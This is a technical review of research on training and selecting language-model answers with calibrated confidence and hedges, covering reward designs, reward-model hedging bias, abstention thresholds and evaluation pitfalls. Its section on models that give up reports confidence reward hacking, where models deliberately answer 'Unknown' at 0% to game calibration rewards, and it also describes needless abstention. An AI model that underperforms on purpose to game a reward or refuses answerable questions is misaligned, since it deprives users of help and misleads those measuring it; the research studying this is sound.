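Training with stated confidence thresholds failed with Qwen3-4B, a small open model. It refused about equally often whatever the threshold, and it refused too much even when errors carried no penalty. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* reports success with stated thresholds, so the method can work, but its success seems to depend on the details of training.

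The researchers then had the model state a confidence $q$ and no longer told it the threshold. They imagined applying every possible threshold to the same response. The model counts as answering when its confidence is at least $t$ and as abstaining otherwise. After rescaling, a right answer earns 1, a wrong one −1, and an abstention $2t-1$. Averaged over all thresholds from 0 to 1, the reward for a right answer is

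$$\int_0^q 1\,dt + \int_q^1 (2t-1)\,dt \;=\; 2q - q^2 \;=\; 1-(1-q)^2$$

and for a wrong one it is $-q^2$. That is exactly the RLCR reward. Rewarding calibrated confidence is therefore the same as preparing a model for every error penalty at once, and a user can choose a threshold later without retraining it.

This version worked much better. On BeyondAIME, a set of 100 very hard maths problems, a smoothed version of ECE was 0.18, compared with 0.56 after training with right-or-wrong rewards. AUROC was 0.90, compared with 0.79, and accuracy was slightly higher.

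The researchers also describe calibration as a skill that transfers to new subjects, but the evidence is mixed. On SimpleQA's factual questions, the maths-trained model's AUROC rose from 0.56 to 0.70 and its calibration error fell from 0.82 to 0.46. With that much error remaining and only about 6% of its answers right, the model was still far too confident.

They also tested confidence in individual steps of a solution, although they had known answers only for the final result. They used the lowest confidence of any step as the confidence in the whole solution, and based the reward on it. Multiplying the confidences worked less well for judging steps. Ten steps at 80% each multiply to 11%, so a model's confidence in the whole solution can be suitably low even when it is overconfident about every step. With the lowest-step rule, the AUROC for individual steps rose from 0.62 to 0.79.

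### Correcting the reward model

Leng and colleagues designed two methods for training with a reward model instead of known answers. They built both on PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm.

PPO-M changes the reward model. Leng and colleagues took ordinary pairs of preferred and rejected answers and made two copies of each answer, one with a random high confidence score and one with a random low score. They then fine-tuned an existing reward model to favour the high-confidence copy of the preferred answer and the low-confidence copy of the rejected one. Afterwards, the model gave poor answers higher rewards when they stated low confidence, and its choices between answers without confidence scores hardly changed.

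PPO-C leaves the reward model alone and changes the reward. It removes the stated confidence $s$ from the answer, gets a score $\hat r$ for what remains, and compares that with a running average $\bar r$ of recent scores. The reward is

$$r = \hat r + 2\,(\hat r-\bar r)\,(s-0.5)$$

If an answer scores 1 point above average, stating 90% confidence adds 0.8 points and stating 10% subtracts 0.8. For an answer 1 point below average, the signs reverse. The reward model doesn't receive the stated confidence, so it can't reward that confidence directly.

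But this formula is not a proper scoring rule. The adjustment is linear in $s$, so the best report is always at one end of the scale. If an answer's expected score is even slightly above average, stating 100% earns the most reward, and there is never a reason to state 60%. PPO-M has a related gap, since its training pairs contain only scores from 0 to 3 and from 7 to 10 and don't show how a 5 should be treated.

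Both methods also measure whether an answer is better than the alternative or better than average, instead of whether it is right. On a hard question, the better of two answers can still be wrong.

The results are correspondingly modest. Leng and colleagues found lower calibration error than with ordinary PPO across their tests. On grade-school maths, PPO-M reduced their Llama model's ECE by 6.4 percentage points and raised its accuracy by 2.7 points. Bani-Harouni and colleagues tested both methods on TriviaQA and found an ECE of 0.33 for PPO-M and 0.36 for PPO-C, about the same as the 0.35 of an untrained model. That comparison may be unfair, because both models were less accurate than the untrained one, which suggests different starting points, and because Rewarding Doubt was trained on TriviaQA itself.

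### From numbers to words

Most people don't ask a chatbot for a probability, so a model with accurate numbers still needs to turn them into suitable hedges. Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, do this by fine-tuning a model on its own answers, with hedges added:

1. They sample ten answers to each of 5,654 factual questions.
2. For each answer, they count how many of the other answers don't contradict it.
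3. They convert that share into a phrase, using research on how people interpret such phrases. A share of 40–55% becomes "possible", 55–70% becomes "likely", and anything above 90% becomes "certain".
4. A second language model works the phrase into the answer.
5. The original model trains on the hedged answers.

They call this Faithful Uncertainty Tuning. It needs no known answers, so it teaches honesty but not calibration.

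Training raised the faithfulness score of OLMo 2 13B, an open model, from 0.52 to 0.78, while prompting the untrained model to express uncertainty raised it only to 0.58. But a model that put the same middling hedge on every answer would score about 0.75, as explained earlier, so 0.78 alone doesn't show that the trained model fits its hedges to individual answers. The published examples are more reassuring, since the model called it "very likely" that Woody Allen directed *Anything Else* and "unlikely" that Bryan Elsley directed *Two of Us*.

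The wording of the second example is also unclear. The model's best guess can have a low chance of being right, but "It is unlikely that Bryan Elsley was the director" sounds more like a denial than a guess. "My best guess is Bryan Elsley, but he probably isn't the director" would be clearer.

Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*, treat numerical confidence scores separately from the wording of uncertainty. Their method, RLMF, first trains a model to give every sentence a confidence score. Training rewards scores that match how consistently the model makes the same claim across repeated samples. It also rewards correct answers and calibrated confidence, so the method uses known answers.

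The "metacognitive" part, which concerns the model's knowledge of its own performance, comes next. The model predicts what share of its sentence scores will match the samples, and training compares this prediction $F_{\text{pred}}$ with the actual share $F_{\text{actual}}$. If an answer's scores match better than average, training multiplies the credit for that by

$$1 + \bigl[1-(F_{\text{pred}}-F_{\text{actual}})^2\bigr]$$

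If 80% of the scores match and the model predicted 80%, the credit doubles. If the model predicted 20%, the credit grows by a factor of only 1.64. Finally, a separate language model replaces the numbers with hedges and edits the text to read naturally.

Liu and colleagues trained on 2,000 questions from one factual dataset and tested on ten datasets, including long maths solutions. These are the average results on a revised version of the faithfulness score:

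| Method | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 0.60 | 0.54 |
| Faithful Uncertainty Tuning | 0.66 | 0.67 |
| RLMF without the self-prediction | 0.77 | 0.51 |
| RLMF, numbers | 0.84 | 0.83 |
| RLMF, rewritten as hedges | 0.82 | 0.83 |

Changing the numbers to words lost very little. Liu and colleagues also found that the RLMF scores followed the model's consistency at both low and high confidence, which a uniform hedge couldn't do. Human judges preferred the rewritten hedges to those from Faithful Uncertainty Tuning at least 95% of the time for variety, naturalness, helpfulness and fit with the context.

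Their tests also suggest that Faithful Uncertainty Tuning can reduce accuracy more than its creators found. Eikema and colleagues reported losses of 0.5 to 3.6 percentage points on short factual questions. In the broader tests, Qwen's accuracy fell from 55% to 38%, though Llama's stayed at 31%.

More faithful confidence wasn't always more accurate. Llama's Brier score was 0.26 with the self-prediction step and 0.20 without it (lower is better). For Qwen, the step improved both faithfulness and the Brier score.

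### Models that give up

A calibration reward can teach a model to answer badly on purpose. If the reward is only the negative Brier score, an answer with an honest 60% confidence loses 0.24 points on average, while an obviously wrong answer with 0% confidence is perfectly calibrated and loses nothing.

The extra point for a right answer prevents this, but only if it is large enough. Suppose the Brier penalty has weight $k$. An honest answer then earns

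$$p - k\,p(1-p)$$

on average, and giving up earns 0. With $k = 1$ this is $p^2$, so trying always pays. With $k = 2$, trying pays only when the chance of being right is above 50%. Take the model from the earlier example that names Palau's capital correctly 40% of the time. An honest guess would lose it 0.08 points on average, so it does better to write "Unknown" and state 0%.

Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, call this confidence reward hacking and show that it happens in practice. They trained Qwen 2.5 3B with several rewards, including one that adds a point for a right answer to the logarithmic score. In theory, giving up pays under that reward whenever the chance of being right is below about 65%. This was the accuracy on a version of HotpotQA with some of the source paragraphs removed:

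| Reward | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right or wrong only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| With Brier penalty, weight 1 | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| With Brier penalty, weight 2 | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| With logarithmic score | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% |
| Brier score alone | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

With a weight of 2, accuracy fell by about a sixth on easy questions and by more than half on hard ones. This is consistent with a model that stops trying when it predicts a low chance of success. A hedged guess would be most useful to a reader on the hard questions.

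The theory shows when giving up earns more reward than answering, but not when a model will learn to give up. On one set of maths problems, the weight of 2 had almost no effect on accuracy. On another, the model gave up on nearly every problem, even though it solved about half of the easy ones when trained with right-or-wrong rewards.

This limits how far a developer can correct for a reward model that favors confident answers. Giving the Brier term ten times the weight would reduce the exaggerated confidence, but with only 1 point for a right answer, the model would score higher by giving up whenever its chance of success was below 90%. The developer would have to raise the reward for right answers as well. Rewarding Doubt doesn't reward correctness, but it avoids the problem by fixing the answer before it scores the confidence.

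Tan and colleagues also built rewards that are safe from this kind of gaming but punish overconfidence more than underconfidence, or the reverse. The trained models mostly erred in the intended direction. A developer who expects some calibration error to remain could use a reward that punishes overconfidence more, to make the model err towards caution.

### Needless abstention

Reward schemes that let a model say "I don't know" can have a similar effect. A common version gives 1 point for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer, so answering has a higher expected score than abstaining when the model has more than a 50% chance of being right. But the reward for abstaining is the same whether or not the model could have answered correctly.

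Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CalibraRL*, looked for missed opportunities of this kind. They took questions to which a Llama 3 8B model had replied "I don't know" and sampled further replies. When these gave an answer, accuracy was often low, but it was above 50% on some questions and close to 100% on a few.

Their remedy sets the reward for abstaining separately for each question. During training, the model writes several replies to a question. From the right and wrong answers among them, the method estimates the probability $c$ that the model's accuracy on that question is below 50%. An abstention then earns

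$$0.5\,(2c-1)$$

If one sampled answer is right and five are wrong, $c$ is 0.94 and the reward for abstaining is 0.44, but it falls to −0.44 if five are right and one is wrong. If every reply is an abstention, the reward is 0 because there is no evidence either way.

Zhang and colleagues reward a correct answer with 1 and a wrong answer with −1, then subtract half the Brier score of the model's average token probability. A wrong answer therefore never earns more than −1, so the model can't gain by giving a bad answer with low confidence. They report that the full method reduced average expected calibration error by 30.8% across two models and three question sets.

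This confidence comes from token probabilities, though, so hedging in the text doesn't directly increase the reward. As with the error penalties discussed earlier, a model that is probably wrong usually gets a higher reward by abstaining than by hedging a guess.

When a question lacks the information needed to answer it, a model could say "there isn't enough information" with full confidence, or guess with near-zero confidence. Tan and colleagues leave open whether training should encourage the first response or the second.

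### Training without an answer key

The methods need different things during training:

| Method | What training needs |
|---|---|
| RLCR | Known answers |
| Rewarding Doubt | Known answers |
| Behaviourally calibrated reinforcement learning | Known answers |
| CalibraRL | Known answers and several replies to each question |
| RLMF | Known answers, repeated samples and a model to rewrite the text |
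| Faithful Uncertainty Tuning | Repeated samples and a model to add the hedges |
| PPO-M | Preference pairs and a reward model |
| PPO-C | A reward model |

The strongest calibration results come from methods that check each answer against a known one. That works for trivia and maths, but many questions have no single right answer. An essay on the causes of a war can be partly right, but Tan and colleagues note that their theory doesn't cover partial credit.

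Repeated samples can help with open-ended questions, because a model can compare its claims across several drafts without knowing which are true. The comparison shows only whether the model is consistent. Drafts can also differ because they cover different points, which is weak evidence about whether any one claim is in doubt.

Another option is to let an LLM judge or a reward model decide whether an answer is right, and still score the confidence with a proper scoring rule. Bani-Harouni and colleagues suggest this but didn't test it. The judge should see the answer without its confidence or hedges, as the reward model does in PPO-C. Otherwise the judge's lower scores for hedged answers would reward the model for expressing confidence.

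Even then, the model would learn to predict the judge's verdict instead of the truth. In the earlier test of judges, GPT-4o accepted 92.7% of right answers and 17.9% of wrong ones when the answers had no hedges. A model trained against that judge would do best to state 63% for an answer with a 60% chance of being right, which is close, but 33% for an answer with a 20% chance and 89% for one with a 95% chance. GPT-4o also had the correct answers for comparison. Without them, on an open-ended question, a judge would probably accept more errors that sound plausible, and the training would reward high confidence in those errors.

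## How can reranking and filtering keep calibrated hedges?

Developers can keep more of a system's honest hedges without retraining the language model that writes them. They can correct the scorer, or they can hide hedges from it and add suitable ones after it has chosen an answer. Either way, they still have to measure the selected answers, because a fix can look perfect on a test set and fail in use.

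### Removing the hedging signal from a reward model

A reward model converts an answer into a long list of internal numbers, called activations, and its last layer turns these into a score. Fein and colleagues looked for the part of the activations that records hedging. They ran matched pairs like those in their audit through each reward model and took the difference between the average activations of the hedged and plain versions. Scaled to length 1, this difference gives a direction:

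$$p = \frac{\bar h_{\text{hedged}} - \bar h_{\text{plain}}}{\lVert \bar h_{\text{hedged}} - \bar h_{\text{plain}}\rVert}$$

For every new answer, they then subtracted the part of its activations $h$ that lies along this direction, before the last layer computed the score:

$$h' = h - \alpha\,(p\cdot h)\,p$$

With only two activations, if $h = (2, 1)$ and $p = (0.6, 0.8)$, the part of $h$ along $p$ has size 2, and removing it fully leaves $(0.8, -0.6)$. A strength of $\alpha = 1$ removes the whole signal, 0.5 leaves half of it, and 1.5 reverses it. The method needs no retraining, and 500 example questions were enough for most of the benchmarks.

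In the audit, a hedge on the right answer had often made it lose to a plain wrong one. The correction removed nearly all of that effect, averaged over the four benchmarks:

| Reward model | Hedged right answer wins, before | After | Drop due to the hedge, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, Llama 8B | 45.7% | 72.2% | 27.1 | 0.8 |
| Skywork, Qwen 8B | 53.1% | 74.2% | 23.1 | 1.8 |
| Skywork, Qwen 0.6B | 28.1% | 59.5% | 30.6 | −1.5 |
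| Allen Institute, Llama 8B | 52.1% | 74.5% | 22.6 | 0.5 |
| DeBERTa | 40.1% | 49.1% | 9.4 | −3.6 |

The correction hardly changed general accuracy. The paper reports a mean of 70.1% on RewardBench 2 both before and after it, but the individual models' scores afterward average 69.8%, mainly because DeBERTa lost two points.

However, this correction makes a reward model neutral about hedges without making it reward calibrated ones. If the last layer is a weighted sum, as it usually is, full removal makes the average scores of the hedged and plain example answers equal. A good scorer would still give a higher score to the plain version of an answer it can identify as right. After the correction, the four newer models did so in only 55% to 77% of cases where they had ranked the right answer first.

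They did become more sensitive to their own mistakes. On PlausibleQA, the Llama-based Skywork model originally preferred the plain version of the right answer 98.8% of the time when it had ranked that answer first and 87.2% when it hadn't. Afterwards the figures were 74.3% and 23.1%, so the blanket penalty had obscured some useful information. The gap was much smaller on the maths problems, where the figures were 59.9% and 50.8%.

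Fein and colleagues made a separate correction for the labels "low", "medium" and "high" confidence, with one direction for each label. At full strength, it raised the correlation between the preferred label and correctness from 0.18 to 0.39 in the larger Qwen-based Skywork model. It lowered the correlation from 0.35 to 0.13 in the Llama-based Skywork model and from 0.27 to 0.10 in the Allen Institute's model, probably because their preferences between labels already carried information about correctness. Half strength did no harm in either of these two models. A team would therefore have to choose the strength for each reward model, using questions with known answers.

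One direction seems to capture the audit's stock phrase well. After Fein and colleagues removed it, a simple classifier could barely separate the two classes of example (AUROC between 0.52 and 0.56, down from between 0.81 and 1.00). But a "possibly" deep in a long answer may be represented differently. For the length correction, the only one they tested in best-of-N selection, they found a new direction from the longest and shortest answers to general prompts instead of reusing the one from maths solutions. A hedging correction may also need a new direction, found from answers to general prompts.

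A developer without access to the activations can use soft best-of-N, which draws the final answer at random, with higher odds for higher-scored candidates. If the odds are proportional to $e^{s \cdot \text{score}}$, a deduction of 0.41 points cuts a hedged answer's odds by a third at $s = 1$ and by less than a fifth at $s = 0.5$. Lowering $s$ also weakens the preference for good answers. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) found that very soft selection lost most of the benefit of selection in tests on robot-control models.

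### Scoring the content and adding the hedge afterwards

A system could remove the hedges from a copy of each candidate answer before scoring, so that hedging can't lower an answer's score. It could then choose the best copy and add a hedge based on a separate estimate of confidence.

A language model can strip out the hedges. Liu and Cohan wrote a prompt for picking out the hedging phrases in a sentence while leaving its factual content alone, which is most of what this step needs. Statements like "Historians disagree about the cause" are harder to handle. The statement expresses uncertainty, but it is also the content of the answer, so deleting it would make the answer less accurate.

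The alternative is to put the same hedge in front of every candidate, so that a fixed penalty for hedging lowers every score equally. The EMBER benchmark gives this some support, since judges were about as accurate when both answers contained hedges as when neither did. Adding a shared hedge works less well when some candidates already contain hedges.

Yeh, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration*, built and tested the steps after scoring. Their system chooses by majority instead of using a reward model:

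1. The model answers a question 20 times.
2. A language model groups the answers by meaning, ignoring any hedges.
3. The system keeps the first answer in the largest group, and uses the group's share of the 20 as its raw confidence $c$.
4. A formula corrects this confidence, using what the researchers learned from similar questions with known answers.
5. The system looks up five phrases that express about that much confidence.
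6. A language model rewrites the answer to match them.

The correction in the fourth step is

$$c' = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\ln\frac{c}{1-c}\,+\,b)}}$$

where $w$ and $b$ come from the first 30% of each question set. With invented values of $w = 0.5$ and $b = -0.7$, an answer that 19 of 20 samples support would get 68% confidence, and one that 10 of 20 support would get 33%.

To build the list of phrases, Yeh and colleagues had three small language models rate how confident sentences sounded with each phrase in them. They stored both the average and the spread of the ratings, because people read the same words differently. *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) gives both 30% and 70% as reasonable readings of "I believe". The system first finds 30 phrases with a similar average, then keeps the five whose spread also fits best.

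Averaged over five open models, these were the results when confidence came from agreement between samples. The ECE here is a version that allows for the spread of readings, and both measures use how confident the wording sounded:

| Questions | ECE, ordinary prompt | ECE, told to hedge | ECE, rewritten | AUROC, ordinary prompt | AUROC, told to hedge | AUROC, rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
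| MMLU | 0.21 | 0.18 | 0.10 | 0.51 | 0.57 | 0.64 |
| SQuAD 2.0 | 0.32 | 0.31 | 0.13 | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.59 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.37 | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.61 | 0.63 | 0.66 |

Rewriting cut the calibration error roughly in half, while asking the models to hedge did little. The wording became only moderately better at separating right answers from wrong ones, so much of the improvement probably came from sounding less sure overall. Better phrases wouldn't improve the separation much, because agreement between the samples separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of only about 0.65.

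When Yeh and colleagues fitted the correction on one question set and used it on another, ECE still fell by 30% to 62%. But the models were overconfident on all three sets, so a correction that lowered confidence was bound to help somewhat. It could do harm on questions where a model is too cautious.

The three models that rated the phrases also rated the finished answers, which could make the method look better than it is. Their ratings had a rank correlation of 0.85 with human ratings, but their prompt included human judgements of hedges from the same source.

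When this method is used with a reward model, the confidence estimate has to be for the answer the reward model selected. If only 3 of 16 samples support that answer, the estimate should start from 3/16, even if 10 samples agree on something else. *Certified by Abstention* showed that a threshold set on unselected answers can fail on selected ones, so the correction should also come from answers selected in the same way. A system that already draws 16 answers for best-of-N has the samples it needs, so the extra work is in the stripping, grouping and rewriting.

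### Saying "I don't know" when even the best answer scores low

Best-of-N selection returns the best candidate even when all the candidates are bad. *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, 2022) describes GopherCite, a system that can decline to answer instead. It searches the web, writes up to 64 answers with supporting quotes, and chooses the one with the highest reward-model score. If that score is below a fixed threshold, it replies "I don't know".

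Human raters judged whether each answer was plausible and supported by its quote. On 115 factual questions, 80% passed when the system answered everything, and more than 90% passed when it answered only the 70% of questions with the highest reward model scores. On 121 questions that asked for explanations, the share rose from 67% to more than 80%. The reward model's score was a better basis for abstaining than the probability the language model gave its own answer.

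A supported answer can still be false. On TruthfulQA, which contains many misleading questions, 59% of a GopherCite model's answers were plausible and supported, but only 22% were truthful and informative. When asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, the system answered "wings" and quoted the slogan. A threshold on a score for plausibility and support won't filter out such mistakes.

A fixed threshold also assumes that scores mean the same thing on every question. Lamparth and colleagues point out that training on comparisons doesn't guarantee this, because it fixes only the differences between scores for the same prompt. A reward model could score two answers to one question 2 and 1, and two answers to another question 7 and 6, even if the two pairs are equally good. With a threshold of 3, the system would refuse the first question and answer the second. GopherCite may have avoided this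 problem because Menick and colleagues also trained its reward model to predict whether each answer was plausible and supported, which ties the scores to a fixed standard.

Newer work trains a separate model for this decision. In *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) had Qwen3-14B produce short answers and trained a selector to predict which were right. The system showed an answer only if the selector's estimate was above a threshold $t$. Abstaining scored zero, and the penalty for errors was set so that answering had a positive expected score only when the probability of being right was above $t$.

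On TriviaQA, across thresholds of 65% and 85%, the selector answered 30.9% of questions with an error rate of 14.5%. An older filter, based on Qwen's own calibrated judgement of the same answers, answered 20.2% with an error rate of 23.0%. At the 85% threshold, the older filter answered only two of 2,000 questions.

The selector transferred less well to a second set, NQ-Open. It beat the filter there, but its average score was −0.012, so refusing every question would have scored higher. Strict grading may partly explain the low score. In a review of 150 responses, 40 that the automatic grader had marked wrong were right. With those grades corrected, the score was still slightly negative but no longer clearly below zero.

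Language models are poor at following a threshold stated in their instructions, although stating it there would be simpler than applying it externally. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) cites a test in which GPT-4o declined 47% of questions when it was supposed to answer at any confidence above 10%. An external threshold applies the same cutoff every time, but only to an estimate. *Knowing When to Quit* (2026), which studies when to stop a model partway through its reasoning, sets its cutoff to produce a chosen rate of abstention and warns that this doesn't correspond directly to a cutoff on the true value.

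A filter should score each answer with its hedges removed, whatever threshold it uses. Otherwise a penalty for hedging could push "I think it's Ngerulmud" below the threshold, and the system would replace a useful guess with "I don't know". A system with calibrated confidence estimates could also use two cutoffs, for instance abstaining below 20% confidence and hedging between 20% and 80%.

### Why a fixed test set isn't enough

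Developers usually check a corrected reward model on a fixed set of answers, such as RewardBench 2 or a collection of matched pairs. Lamparth and colleagues prove that developers cannot reliably determine from any such test whether a correction has removed a bias or moved it to another feature of the answers.

Suppose a reward model deducts 0.4 points for a hedge and adds 0.4 points for every 100 extra words, and neither feature has anything to do with quality. A developer removes the deduction for hedges and then uses the reward model to select answers from two language models:

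- Model A's hedged answers are as long as its plain ones. Removing the deduction lets quality decide between them.
- Model B's hedged answers are 100 words longer. The two biases used to cancel out, and now the hedged answers win by 0.4 points for being long. Selection makes the output longer and adds needless hedges.

The developer's test set is the same in both cases, so it gives the same result even though the correction worked for one model and made the other worse.

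The proof uses this idea. Lamparth and colleagues hold the test answers, the reward model, the correction and the true quality of every answer fixed, and change only the language model that the reward model will guide. They construct four language models with four different outcomes:

| Outcome | True quality | Other unwanted features |
|---|---|---|
| Success | Rises | Don't change |
| Contaminated success | Rises | Change |
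| Displaced bias | Falls or stays level | Change |
| Overcorrection | Falls | Don't change |

Any score computed from the fixed answers must be the same in all four cases. A larger or better-labelled test set doesn't solve this, because it still doesn't show what the language model will write.

A second theorem shows that the four outcomes become distinguishable if the test also includes answers produced under the original and the corrected reward model. This requires a measure of true quality and a list of features to watch, and it will miss a shift in any unlisted feature. For factual questions, accuracy can stand in for quality.

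Their retest of a published length correction shows that a fixed-set statistic can mislead. Across all prompts together, the correction cut the average correlation between length and score from 0.316 to 0.037. But best-of-N compares only answers to the same prompt. Among answers to the same maths question, the correlation with length became stronger in the four newer reward models, and for one of them best-of-N accuracy fell by 3.6 points. The length-penalty experiment described earlier shows the same danger in training. The same could happen with hedging, so a test should compare hedged and plain answers to the same question.

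Lamparth and colleagues advise anyone who proposes a correction to:

- apply it in best-of-N selection or a short training run, and report what happens to quality
- report changes in features that the correction didn't target, such as confidence
- report how much the correction stretched or shrank the scores
- repeat the test with at least two language models from different families

In one Skywork model, correcting for hedging shrank the average score gap between better and worse responses from 20.2 points to 5.2. A change of scale alone doesn't affect which answer best-of-N selects, but in reinforcement learning it would act like a KL penalty about four times as strong. A developer might then credit the correction for changes that came from the stronger effective penalty.

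### A check that a team could run

A team could test its own system with about 1,000 factual questions that have known answers:

1. Write a hedged and a plain version of one right and one wrong answer to each question. Record the average difference in score, separately for right and wrong answers.
2. Draw 16 answers to each question from the language model and score them all.
3. Select the best answer at N = 1, 4 and 16. For N = 4, average over many random sets of four from the same pool.
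4. Choose one of the 16 at random, as a control.
5. Have people or a language model rate how confident each chosen answer sounds, without knowing how the system chose it.
6. Compare the share of answers with hedges, accuracy, average confidence, ECE and the Brier score.

Testing several values of N matters because selection can do more harm at a larger N, as Liu and colleagues also warn. Results for the random choice should match those for N = 1 apart from chance, and if they don't, the sampling or the measurements are faulty. *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) used a similar control for reasoning problems, comparing the best of 16 answers with a random one from the same set.

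The numbers below are invented. As in the earlier examples, a plain answer counts as 90% confident and a hedged one as 50%. Both systems start from the same language model.

| Selection | Hedged answers | Accuracy | Average confidence | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| N = 1 | 40% | 68% | 74% | 0.06 | 0.20 |
| Random choice from 16 | 40% | 68% | 74% | 0.06 | 0.20 |
| Passing system, N = 4 | 34% | 73% | 76% | 0.05 | 0.18 |
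| Passing system, N = 16 | 30% | 76% | 78% | 0.04 | 0.16 |
| Failing system, N = 4 | 18% | 70% | 83% | 0.13 | 0.22 |
| Failing system, N = 16 | 5% | 70% | 88% | 0.18 | 0.24 |

The passing system also loses a quarter of its hedges, but its accuracy rises by eight points and its confidence by only four. In the failing system, confidence rises by 14 points and accuracy by two. A team should decide before the test how much extra overconfidence it will accept. With 1,000 questions, a hedge rate of 40% has a margin of error of about three points, so small differences could be due to chance.

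The team would check a filter by comparing the answers that pass it with a random sample of the same size and counting the questions left with no answer.

The matched pairs help explain why selection removes hedges. If a hedge lowers the score by 0.8 points whether the answer is right or wrong, the scorer is penalising the words themselves, and the team could correct the reward model or strip hedges before scoring. If a hedge barely changes the score in matched pairs but hedges still disappear at N = 16, the cause is something else about the hedged answers, such as their length. Stripping the hedges wouldn't fix that, but adding a calibrated hedge after selection could.
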